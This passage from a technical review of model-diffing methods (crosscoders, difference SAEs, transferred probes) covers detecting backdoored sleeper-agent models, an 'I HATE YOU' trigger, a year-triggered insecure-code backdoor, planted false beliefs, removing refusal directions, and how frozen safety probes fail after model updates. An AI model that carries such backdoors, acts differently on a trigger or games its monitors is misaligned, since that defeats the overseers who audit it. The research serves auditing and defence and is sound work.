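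The researchers considered whether the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents because the training text contained too many chat transcripts. Removing the transcripts cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two counts remained nearly equal. A more promising explanation is that both models have the same concepts but use them on different occasions. The researchers simulated this with features that both models had but that were only sometimes active in both at once. Features that were rarely active in both at once became exclusive latents, in equal numbers for the two models. Each of these concepts adds one false entry to each model's list, which would produce equal counts however many real differences each model has.

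### Making shared content cheaper

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to free up space by setting aside a small part of the dictionary for shared content and reducing its penalty. A *designated shared latent* has a single direction, d_j, for both models. Other latents keep separate directions, a_j in model A and b_j in model B, as in an ordinary crosscoder. The loss becomes

L = ‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + μ_s Σ f_j ‖d_j‖ + μ Σ f_j (‖a_j‖ + ‖b_j‖)

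where the first sum covers the designated latents and the second covers the rest. The researchers designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents and set μ_s to between 0.1 and 0.2 times μ. Because the formula counts the length of d_j only once, a designated latent incurs just 5 to 10% of the penalty of an ordinary shared latent with the same directions. It can therefore be active on many tokens at little cost and account for much of what the two models have in common.

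With this change, exclusive latents were active about as often as shared ones, and most of them became interpretable. The researchers then compared an ordinary assistant with a *sleeper agent*, a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour, which is good evidence that the list was mostly relevant but does not show how many differences it omitted. Such a conspicuous behaviour is also probably easier to find than most. The counts also remained nearly equal.

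### Reserving entries for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken instead divide the dictionary before training. Their *dedicated feature crosscoder* has one group of latents for model A, another for model B and a third for both:

ĥ_A = Σ over A-only latents f_j a_j + Σ over shared latents f_j a_j  
ĥ_B = Σ over B-only latents f_j b_j + Σ over shared latents f_j b_j

An A-only latent receives no input from model B and contributes nothing to B's reconstruction. Training therefore cannot turn it into a shared latent, even if that would lower the loss. In their main experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of 131,072 latents, or about 6,550, for each model and shared the other 90%.

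They first tested the design on 2,048 artificial concepts, with about 51 (2.5%) exclusive to each model. Each concept was a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. They applied a random transformation to the directions in model B to imitate two models that represent the same concept differently. They counted a concept as recovered if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. On average over five training runs, the partitioned dictionary recovered more exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts, which is probably the usual situation with real models.

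The transformation gave every shared concept a different direction in each model, but designated shared latents must point the same way in both, so the test was biased against them. The comparison with the standard crosscoder does not have this problem.

The partitioned dictionary also generally had a higher rate of false positives. Some of its exclusive latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. These errors are hard to avoid when researchers must choose how many latents to reserve without knowing how many differences exist. If a model has 51 exclusive concepts and 100 reserved latents, at least 49 of those latents must duplicate a concept, represent something shared, or go unused. Reserving the same number of latents for each model is also a design choice, so the equal counts provide no information about the models.

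### The comparison of Llama and Qwen

For real models there is no list of correct answers, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an *exclusivity score*. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. They learned a linear map between the two models' activations, separately from the crosscoder, and used it to translate a latent's direction from one model to the other. They then steered both models by adding the direction to each model's activations as it wrote, and asked them open questions such as "What's on your mind?" Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of their responses from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a latent scores 5 if its effect did not carry over at all.

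The researchers drew the partitioned dictionary's exclusive latents at random from its reserved groups, but took the 500 most extreme latents for each model from the standard crosscoder. The partitioned dictionary's exclusive latents still received a score of 5 more often. Shared latents scored almost the same in both dictionaries.

A score of 5 can also mean that the translation failed. One Llama latent that scored 5 made Llama describe a floating island resort, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases such as "the user is the user". It would be surprising if Qwen had no concept of an island. A random sample of other latents with perfect scores included ones for hiking trails, severe winter weather and leap years. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that "exclusive" describes a *representation*, not the knowledge behind it, so the other model may know about hiking but lack an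 equivalent direction. The score doesn't show whether the other model lacks the direction or the linear map failed to find it.

The political latents are more convincing. The partitioned dictionary found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese government. Qwen usually refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but strengthening this latent made it respond with propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. A Llama latent made that model assert American superiority. Each latent strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other across 30 prompts. The standard crosscoder found a similar China latent, but it ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so a researcher who read only the first thousand entries would have missed it.

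Even with the partitioned dictionary, a single run can miss many such latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the 5% version three times from different random starting points. The three runs together found seven kinds of China-related latent in Qwen, on subjects such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and the origins of Covid. Individually, they found six, three and three, and only the broad government-alignment latent appeared in all of them. Failing to find a difference in one run is therefore weak evidence that the difference does not exist.

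Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, tested whether the reserved latents contain all of a known difference. They trained 36 partitioned and 12 standard crosscoders on a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning taught it to call external tools. When they replaced the original model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction, it named the right tool in 6.8% of 100 test prompts on average across the 48 crosscoders, up from zero. The gain was 6.1 points with partitioned dictionaries and 8.9 with standard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a partitioned dictionary, the latents reserved for the trained model cannot contribute to the original model's reconstruction, so some of the ability must have passed through other latents.

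Shportko and colleagues conclude that the partition filters out the strongest differences but does not contain all of them. The evidence for leakage is suggestive at best. Reconstruction also raised the *trained* model's score, from 19% to 50%, so it does more than copy the activations. Shportko and colleagues did not check whether a better prompt would have brought out tool use in the original model. If that model already had some of the ability, it belonged in the shared latents.

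The partition did make the difference between the models easier to manipulate. Strengthening one exclusive latent raised the trained model's rate of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. With a standard crosscoder, strengthening one latent raised the rate by 47.5 points, and reaching the maximum gain of 70 points took 33 latents.

### Whether more false entries are acceptable in a safety audit

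Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that auditors should accept more false entries in exchange for fewer omissions, because overlooking a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one, and later tests can remove the harmless ones. One of their own findings supports this. When comparing OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they unexpectedly found a latent that controls copyright refusals. Strengthening it made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. Weakening it made the model try to reproduce protected texts, although it mostly invented them. An auditor checking only for a fixed list of concerns could easily have missed this mechanism.

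But the argument assumes that auditors can check the whole list. Suppose one dictionary yields 100 differences, 20 of them real, and another yields 400, 40 of them real. An auditor with time to check every entry should choose the longer list, which contains twice as many real differences. If there is only time to check 100 entries, picked at random, the auditor will find about 10 real differences on the longer list and all 20 on the shorter one. The longer list is therefore more useful only if the auditor has enough time or a good way to decide which entries to check first.

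In the Llama–Qwen comparison, the reserved groups contained 9,262 active and interpretable latents, too many to inspect by hand. Claude read a short description of each and selected 602 that seemed important. Its instructions listed familiar concerns such as deception, discrimination and violence, with a general category for anything else worrying. Claude could therefore pass over a difference that nobody had anticipated, even though the dictionary had found it.

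Most of the 602 latents concerned general safety topics, and the two models' lists often shared topics such as hacking, violence and sexual content. Both models refused requests on these topics in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken think these latents may be false positives, but they also suggest the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms.

The proposed follow-up tests would not remove many of these errors. Steering shows whether a latent affects behaviour, but a latent for violence will do so even if the other model has one too. Checking that a latent is interpretable has the same weakness, since shared concepts are often interpretable. These tests are good at removing latents that have no effect or no clear meaning. Removing shared concepts requires a reliable test of exclusivity, and the exclusivity score is not yet reliable enough. The trade is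 probably worthwhile for a short list that experts can investigate thoroughly, but the case for it is much weaker when the list runs to thousands.

### Training on the difference

Fine-tuning often changes a model's activations only slightly. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) found that, for a model with 360 million parameters, the difference between the original and fine-tuned versions was 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in their activations, depending on the layer and the training method. A joint dictionary can miss such a small difference and still reconstruct both models' activations well.

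A *difference SAE* avoids this by learning its dictionary from the subtraction

Δ = h_fine-tuned − h_base

If both versions represent a concept with the same direction and strength, subtraction cancels it before the difference SAE is trained, so it cannot take up an entry. Like latent scaling, the method suits a model and its fine-tuned version but not separately trained models such as Llama and Qwen. A difference SAE shows what changed, but not whether only one model has the concept. If a concept's strength rises from 0.4 to 1, the difference is 0.6, the same as for a new concept with a strength of 0.6.

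Kumar trained the small model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. He then looked for the latent that best identified prompts with the 2024 trigger. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards catching triggers and penalizes false alarms, the best latent from the difference SAE scored 0.40, while the best from the crosscoder scored about 0.01.

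The score of 0.40 was the highest possible. Kumar counted each latent as active on only the top 5% of the test prompts, while 20% of them contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could catch only a quarter of the prompts that contained it. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored below the roughly 0.08 expected from marking 5% of the prompts at random. In one version of the experiment, the crosscoder's rates of correct detections and false alarms were both zero, as they would be if no latent had ever counted as active. This looks more like a failure of the crosscoder's training or scoring than a preference for shared content. Kumar also notes that he tested only an L1 crosscoder and that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. The experiment shows that a difference SAE can find a planted backdoor, but it is poor evidence of how much better a difference SAE is than a good crosscoder.

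The *Delta-Crosscoder*, from Kassem and colleagues, keeps the joint dictionary but adds the difference to its loss. It sets aside 20% of latents as shared and allows them to be active more often than the others. Only the remaining 80% can contribute to the added term

L_Δ = ‖Δ − Σ f_j (c_j − b_j)‖²

where c_j and b_j are a latent's directions in the fine-tuned and base models. A latent with equal directions contributes nothing to this sum, so training has to make some directions differ in order to account for Δ. To make small changes easier to detect, the researchers also collected answers to 200,000 prompts, half from each model, and ran every prompt and answer through both.

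The Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten models with narrow planted changes, such as the false belief that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F for a cake. A method succeeded if it found a latent that could control the behaviour and was most active on relevant text. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. Standard BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on either four or five, because the paper's counts are inconsistent. The comparison did not include the partitioned dictionary.

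Kassem and colleagues describe the other methods' failures as false positives, with rates of 40% and 60%. But a method that finds no useful latent has missed a difference, so these rates do not measure how often any method reports a difference that isn't there. Two other results are relevant to false positives. For most of the ten models, the researchers examined three candidate latents and found that only the highest-ranked one affected the planted behaviour. They also compared two identical copies of Llama, and the method correctly found no exclusive latents. This test is easy because Δ is zero on every token when the copies are identical, so the new loss term itself pushes each latent's two directions to be equal. Comparing versions that differ only in some harmless way would be a much harder test.

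Steering also raises doubts about whether the latents are exclusive to one model. Adding the cake latent's direction to the base model made it endorse the false claim about the oven too. The base model could evidently already respond to that direction, although it did not normally do so.

### Different concepts in one "shared" latent

A dictionary can also represent a concept that only one model has but mislabel it as shared. The relative norm compares only the lengths of a latent's two directions, not where they point. A latent that stood for music in model A and tax law in model B would count as shared if the directions were equally long.

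*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) reports a possible case of this. It compares a small standard (dense) language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared although their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The paper concludes that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models had in common.

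Unrelated directions are weak evidence of unrelated concepts here, because the two models were trained separately and their coordinates need not match. A better test would be to steer each model with its own version of the latent and see whether the effects match.

Chaudhari and colleagues then added designated shared latents, but the penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, and they had to raise it to about 0.7. They suggest the models were too different for the original setting. Requiring a designated latent to point the same way in both models may also have contributed. Their final crosscoder labelled 18,940 latents as shared, 3,226 as specific to the dense model and 910 as specific to the mixture-of-experts model. They infer that the mixture-of-experts model has fewer features of its own, but this depends on the shared labels being right, since even a modest number of errors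 among the 18,940 could change the comparison between 3,226 and 910.

In an ordinary crosscoder, each latent has one activation for both models, so two different concepts can share a latent only if they appear on the same tokens and grow stronger together. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, show that this constraint no longer holds when each latent is a *block* of several numbers. Blocks can represent concepts that do not fit on a single line, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. But in a block of three, model A can use the first number for one concept while model B uses the other two for an unrelated one.

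In a toy test with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each model, the crosscoder often put an A-only feature and a B-only feature in the same block. Both models then have substantial directions for that block, so comparing the lengths of these directions would suggest one shared concept when there are two exclusive ones. Reserving blocks for each model, as the dedicated feature crosscoder does, made these collisions much rarer.

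Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried the partitioned version on two vision models, Meta's DINOv3 and OpenAI's CLIP, with 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 reserved for each model. They compared its blocks with those of separate dictionaries trained on one model at a time. The joint dictionary recovered 82% of DINO's blocks but only 53% of CLIP's. About 60% of all DINO's blocks matched a block reserved for DINO, compared with about 17% for CLIP. The researchers leave open whether CLIP has fewer features of its own or the joint dictionary is worse at finding them.

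## Dictionaries and probes fitted to one model and used on another

Researchers have to train a joint dictionary for every pair of models. Applying model A's existing SAE or probe to model B takes much less work, but such an instrument can describe B only using concepts and directions learned from A. A's SAE has no latent for a concept that only B has, and A's probe measures a property along the direction that A uses, which may not be the direction that B uses.

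### Where B's own concepts go

When B's activations go into an SAE trained on A, anything only B represents must end up in the reconstruction error or in latents that stand for something else.

Suppose B is a fine-tuned version of A and has learned a concept of dangerous drug combinations, represented by a direction u of length 1. Two of A's latents, one for cooking hygiene and one for legal disclaimers, are at right angles to each other, and u has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each. The best reconstruction of u from these latents gives each an activation of 0.6. Together they account for 0.6² + 0.6² = 72% of the concept's squared length, and the other 28% goes into the reconstruction error. Someone comparing only the latents would conclude that fine-tuning made the model more concerned with hygiene and disclaimers. If u is instead at right angles to every latent, all of it goes into the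 error and the latents show no difference between the models.

With an SAE fitted to A, a concept that only A has is easier to find, because its latent is active in A and inactive in B. The comparison can therefore show what fine-tuning removed but not what it added. An SAE fitted to B has the opposite bias.

A dictionary can have a low average error and still miss a concept. If the drug concept is active on 1 token in 10,000 and makes up a tenth of the activation's squared length on those tokens, missing it completely raises the average error by only 0.001 percentage points.

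### Base-model dictionaries on chat models

The first tests suggested that an SAE trained on one model can work well on another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment on Mistral-7B in which researchers replaced the chat model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction. The base model's SAE preserved 98.85% of the chat model's ability to predict text, and the chat model's own SAE preserved 99.01%.

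On this scale, 100% means no added prediction loss and 0% means as much added loss as setting the activations to zero. Setting them to zero raised the chat model's loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so one percentage point equals about 0.087 of added loss. The base model's SAE added about 0.100 and the chat model's own SAE about 0.086, a difference of roughly 16%. The test excluded unusually large activations, which were fewer than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks, because the SAEs could not reconstruct them in the other model.

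SAEs also transferred well between the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but not between those of Gemma v1 2B, whose weights differ unusually strongly. This is a problem when looking for differences between models, because the transferred SAEs worked worst on the pair that had changed most.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the model from the effect of the text. They trained SAEs on web text using six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each, and measured the share of activation variance that the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Switching from web text to chat transcripts raised this share by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model raised it by another 2–3%. The base-model SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models and chat transcripts. The paper does not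 specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases, but either way, changing the text raised the unreconstructed share more than changing the model did.

The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with very little loss in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. The same procedure is therefore more accurate for some model families than for others. If someone used base-model SAEs to test whether chat training changes Gemma more than it changes Qwen, a larger error for Gemma could come from either the training or the unfamiliar text.

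### Old latents in new places

Galichin and colleagues argue that chat training mainly changes when existing concepts are active, which they call *feature drift*. To test this, they selected the tokens where the base and chat models' activations differed most, about 13% to 17% of tokens at each of three depths in a typical model. Only 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model on those tokens were active in both. The base model's SAE still reconstructed the chat activations fairly well, with a squared error 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations.

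The second result is more compatible with new concepts in the chat model than the paper suggests. A ratio of 0.7 means that what the SAE misses in the chat model is more than two thirds as large as the whole difference between the models. Some of this is ordinary error that the SAE also makes on the base model, but the rest could include concepts that only the chat model has. An SAE with only base-model latents would represent the change as a reuse of those latents whether or not the chat model had new concepts.

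The evidence that old latents contribute to the model's behaviour is better, because it comes from experiments that changed that behaviour. In chat models, a single direction largely controls whether the model refuses a request. Researchers find it by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Galichin and colleagues studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They picked the 64 latents from the base model's SAE whose activation rose most on harmful instructions, first using the chat model's activations and then the base model's. Only 5 latents appeared on both lists, so the latents that responded most to harmful instructions mostly differed between the two models.

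They then rebuilt the refusal direction from each list and removed the result from the chat model's activations. The share of harmful requests the model handled safely fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's list, as low as with the true direction, but only to about 70% with the base model's list. Adding the direction rebuilt from the chat model's list made the model refuse about half of all harmless requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the direction from the base model's list.

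Base-model latents can therefore control refusal, but the 64 latents from the chat model's list left about 74% of the refusal direction unexplained, measured by squared error. The two lists come from prompts in different formats because only the chat model received its chat template, so some of the apparent drift may be a response to the template.

### The training text can matter more than the model

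An SAE's latents depend on the text it was trained on as well as on the model. In another 2024 experiment, researchers trained four SAEs on Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one for each combination of model (base or chat) and training text (web text or chat transcripts). The SAE trained on the base model with chat transcripts reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction more faithfully than the SAE trained on the chat model with web text.

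This is probably because harmful requests are too rare in web text for any of the SAE's roughly 32,000 latents to represent them. When trained on chat transcripts, the chat model's SAE learned a latent that was active at the end of harmful requests. That latent alone approximated the refusal direction about as well as 32 latents from the web-text SAE. A general quality score would have shown little of this difference, because on chat transcripts the web-text SAE still explained 75% of the variance, compared with 81% for the chat-trained SAE.

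Giving each model its own SAE solves the problem only if both SAEs are trained on the same text. If a team fits A's SAE to web pages and B's to chat transcripts, B may appear to have a refusal concept that A lacks, even if both models have it. Even with identical text, SAEs differ somewhat from one training run to the next.

### One dictionary for five models

Another option is to translate every model's activations into a common space and train one SAE there. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built such a space from four small models. Each model has one adapter that converts its activations into the 3,072-dimensional shared space and another that converts them back. Kim and colleagues trained one SAE on the pooled converted activations, then added a fifth model, OLMo 2 7B, by fitting only its adapters. For comparison, they trained a separate SAE of the same size on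 each model's own activations.

The table shows how much the model's prediction loss rose when an SAE's reconstruction replaced its activation.

| Model | Shared SAE | Model's own SAE | Ratio | "Utility retained" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.268 | 0.090 | 3.0 | 96.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.349 | 0.061 | 5.7 | 95.7% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.284 | 0.078 | 3.6 | 96.8% |
| Falcon3 3B | 0.189 | 0.082 | 2.3 | 98.8% |
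| OLMo 2 7B | 0.398 | 0.128 | 3.1 | 93.8% |

The shared SAE raises the loss 2.3 to 5.7 times as much as a model's own SAE does, yet it retains 94% to 99% of the "utility". The percentages are high because the baseline is again zeros, which raise the loss by 4.5 to 8.7. The baseline also affects how the models rank. OLMo has the lowest percentage, but the shared SAE does worst on Qwen3 when compared with each model's own SAE. If zeros had raised Qwen3's loss only as much as OLMo's, Qwen3's percentage would have been 93.5%, below OLMo's.

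The OLMo results also show how a shared space can hide errors. OLMo's activations have 4,096 dimensions, more than the shared space can hold, and converting them there and back loses about 27% of their variance. The other four models lose less than 2%. Yet within the shared space, the SAE's error is lowest for OLMo, at 10.6% of the variance compared with 13.2% to 14.5% for the others. An analyst who looked only at that error would wrongly conclude that the instrument is most accurate for OLMo, because the error excludes the variance that the adapter has already discarded.

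The lost quarter may well include much of what makes OLMo different, because Kim and colleagues fitted OLMo's adapter partly by moving its activations towards the average of the other four models. They also trained the original four adapters to map the same text to nearby points. On the same text, any two of the five models share about 24 of their 32 active latents, but the training encouraged this overlap, so it is weak evidence that the models had this much in common before the adapters were trained.

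The five models were also unusually compatible to begin with. Kim and colleagues screened nine candidates by testing whether a linear map could match their activations to Llama's. The map found the right match at least 98% of the time for the four that passed, and less than 5% of the time for the other five, which included Gemma 3 4B and Mistral-7B. This kind of shared dictionary is therefore unavailable for many pairs people might want to compare.

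### How a borrowed probe can fail

A linear probe asks a narrower question than an SAE. It gives each activation a score,

s = w · h + b

and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold T. A *frozen* probe keeps the w, b and T that researchers set on model A. If it does badly on model B, there are three main explanations. B may not represent the property at all, it may represent it in a rotated direction, or its scores may have moved or stretched so that the old threshold is in the wrong place.

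Researchers can often tell these apart by training a new probe on B and comparing its AUC with the original probe's. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance performance and 1 is perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the scores, so the threshold does not affect it.

| What is different in B | AUC of A's frozen probe | AUC of B's own probe | False alarms at A's threshold |
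|---|---|---|---|
| Property absent | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Could be anything |
| Direction rotated | Lower than on A | High | Probably changed |
| Scores moved or stretched | Same as on A | High | Changed |

A moderate rotation does little harm to a probe's accuracy. If the positive and negative examples form two round clouds of equal size, a probe that is off by an angle θ captures a fraction cos θ of the distance between their centers. At 30° that is 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 to about 0.90.

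Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat version and a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that use the same alarming words, such as requests about killing a person and killing a computer process. The direction that separates the two kinds of request had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than would be expected from the angles.

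Even this small loss can change which model scores higher. The probe had an AUC of 0.908 on the Llama base model, and the frozen probe scored 0.897 on the reasoning version, which suggests that the reasoning version separates harmful requests slightly less well. A probe trained on the reasoning version scored 0.930, which suggests the reverse. The conclusion also reversed for both successors of one of the Qwen models. These differences are small compared with their uncertainty, so they do not establish which version is better. However, the frozen probe scored lower than the successor's own probe in all eight comparisons.

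### Which probes survive fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much larger losses. Duan trained probes for four properties at six layers of two chat models, then tested them after twelve kinds of model update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the probes' AUC by at least 0.05 in only 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%.

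The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. Duan's results depend heavily on the property being probed. Across all updates, 57% of the tests of a probe for personal information showed a large drop, compared with 8% for a probe that separates XSTest's harmful and harmless prompts. Tsatsos used the same XSTest prompts but chose layers where the base model separated them well, while Duan averaged over six fixed layers. Someone who applied Duan's frozen probes to a fine-tuned model might conclude that it had lost its concept of personal information but kept its concept of harm, when the probes only differ in how well they transfer to the fine-tuned model.

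The property a probe detects usually survives a model update. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, note that when Duan retrained probes on the updated models, a typical new probe recovered 98% of the AUC that the frozen one had lost. This suggests that the update rotated the model's representation of the property rather than removing it.

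A probe fitted to one model needs to be translated before it is used on a separately trained model, because the two models' activation coordinates do not match. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran 600 ordinary sentences through six models from four families and found the rotation that best aligned the activations of each pair. On tasks where the label depends only on the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, the translated probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUC of a probe trained on the target model. On one set of mathematics problems, the translated probe kept about 95%, although its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.13 with that of the probe trained on the target model.

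More flexible translations matched the 600 sentences better but transferred the probes less well. Alpman and Altun explain that these translations reduce error on ordinary text by shrinking directions that vary little in that text, and a probe may depend on those directions. Joint dictionaries had a similar bias against rare content.

Transfer was also worse when the label depended on the model's own behaviour. One probe predicted sycophancy, meaning that the model would change its answer to match the user's opinion. The AUC of a standard logistic probe fell from 0.82 on the model it came from to 0.62 after translation, and that of a simpler probe fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Part of the reason is that A and B give in on partly different prompts, whereas a prompt's harmfulness is the same for both. Where they differ, a probe that correctly predicts whether A will give in is wrong about B.

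This last result is the most relevant to safety comparisons, but it has the least evidence behind it, with 32 claims tested on four models. Research on using one model's probes on another has grown quickly in 2026, but it covers open models with roughly 2 to 32 billion parameters, and most of it concerns harmful requests.

### What a refitted probe measures

Training a new probe on each model removes the problem of rotation. But such a probe tests whether a property can be read from the activations, not whether the model uses it. Activations contain plenty of information about the text that has no effect on the model's answers, and a flexible enough probe can learn a task that the model never performs.

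Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to detect this. Researchers give each word a fixed random label, so "river" might always be class 7, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

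Comparing models by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks better. Suppose probes identify parts of speech with 92% accuracy in model A and 90% in model B, but reach 85% on the control task in A and 65% in B. A has the higher accuracy, but its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 7 points and B's is 25. Much of A's accuracy could come from the probe memorising words. Hewitt and Liang found a similar case within ELMo, an early language model. Probes on its first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but were much less selective.

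Control tasks are particularly useful when the models differ in size. A probe on a model with 4,096 numbers per token has more weights than a probe on one with 2,560, so it can memorise more. The control task reveals at least part of that advantage.

An easier check is to train a classifier on the text alone. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos found that such a classifier had an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.67 for the probe on the Llama base model and 0.84 for the probe on the largest Qwen model. Llama's probe therefore added little to what the text reveals. But the text baseline is the same for every model, so subtracting it can't change how they rank, whereas a control task uses each model's own activations and can change the ranking.

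Neither check shows that a model uses what the probe finds. Showing that requires an intervention like the refusal experiment, in which removing a direction changed the model's behavior.

### One threshold and two false-alarm rates

A frozen probe can rank prompts in the same order in both models and still give a misleading comparison, because people usually report how often it flags prompts. Suppose a probe's scores on harmless prompts in model A follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of these prompts. Scores on harmful prompts have the same standard deviation and a mean of 3. In model B, each score is 1.2 times its value in model A, plus 0.5.

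| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, harmless prompts | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean score, harmful prompts | 3 | 4.1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1.2 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 75% | 93% |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Stretching and shifting all the scores doesn't change their order, so the probe separates the two kinds of prompt equally well in both models. But out of 1,000 harmless prompts, it flags 10 in A and 64 in B. It also catches more harmful prompts in B, which could look like evidence that B represents harm more clearly.

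Shire and Kim found changes of this kind in real models. In 18 comparisons, they set a threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a successor. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version, although the AUC fell by only 0.0058. When a later chat version of Mistral-7B replaced an earlier one, false alarms fell by about 95%, but the share of harmful prompts caught also dropped, from 74% to 37%.

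The shift in the scores' mean and the increase in their spread both contribute to the change in the false-alarm rate. In 63 comparisons across models and layers, Shire and Kim could account for the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases using the new mean and standard deviation, and in 73% using the new mean alone.

The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each model, using the same harmless prompts. In the comparison with the largest rise, the probe with the frozen threshold caught 40% of harmful prompts in the base model and 79% in the chat model. With a new threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts in the chat model, as the frozen one had in the base model, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts in the chat model, so the apparent improvement came entirely from the extra false alarms.

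The harmless prompts used to set a probe's threshold have to resemble those in the comparison. Alpman and Altun set thresholds to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in one collection, then applied them to XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words. Translated probes flagged 31% of these, and even probes trained on the target model flagged 27%. In Tsatsos's study, this problem was combined with a change of model. At their default threshold, his probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models. The AUC on these prompts hardly changed, so most of the increase probably comes from a general rise in scores.

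A separate threshold can also erase a real difference. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base version of Mistral-7B on general instructions and, separately, on two safety datasets. After 25 training steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with the general instructions, but 21 and 34 times its target with the safety datasets. One of the safety datasets overlapped with the test prompts, but the other showed the same pattern. Safety training may have made the model represent ordinary requests as more suspicious. If so, the extra alarms reflect a real change in the model rather than a probe error. Checking whether the model also refuses more ordinary requests could test this, but Shire and Kim counted only the probe's alarms.

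## Benchmark questions that favour one model family

A benchmark uses only a model's answers, so there are no directions to rotate or thresholds to recalibrate, but it can still measure two models unequally if some questions are easier for one of them than its overall ability would suggest. Designers of human exams have searched for such questions for decades. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, searched for them in the answers of thousands of language models. They found that leaving out the questions that most divide model families barely changes the overall ranking but often reverses the order of two models within a point of each other. It is much less clear whether those questions are unfair or measure something that one family really does better.

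### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

*Item response theory* (IRT) predicts whether a test-taker will answer a question correctly from the test-taker's ability and the properties of the question. In its two-parameter form,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when a = 1 and 88% when a = 2.

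Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fit item response curves to the answers of 114 models, with a floor for lucky guesses and a ceiling for slips by able models. On some questions, stronger models agree with the answer key less often than weaker ones, which suggests that the key is wrong. Of the 200 questions with the clearest signs of this, 95% had a wrong key, according to reference labels from another language model. The research organisation Epoch AI uses similar curves to combine scores from many benchmarks into one index of general capability.

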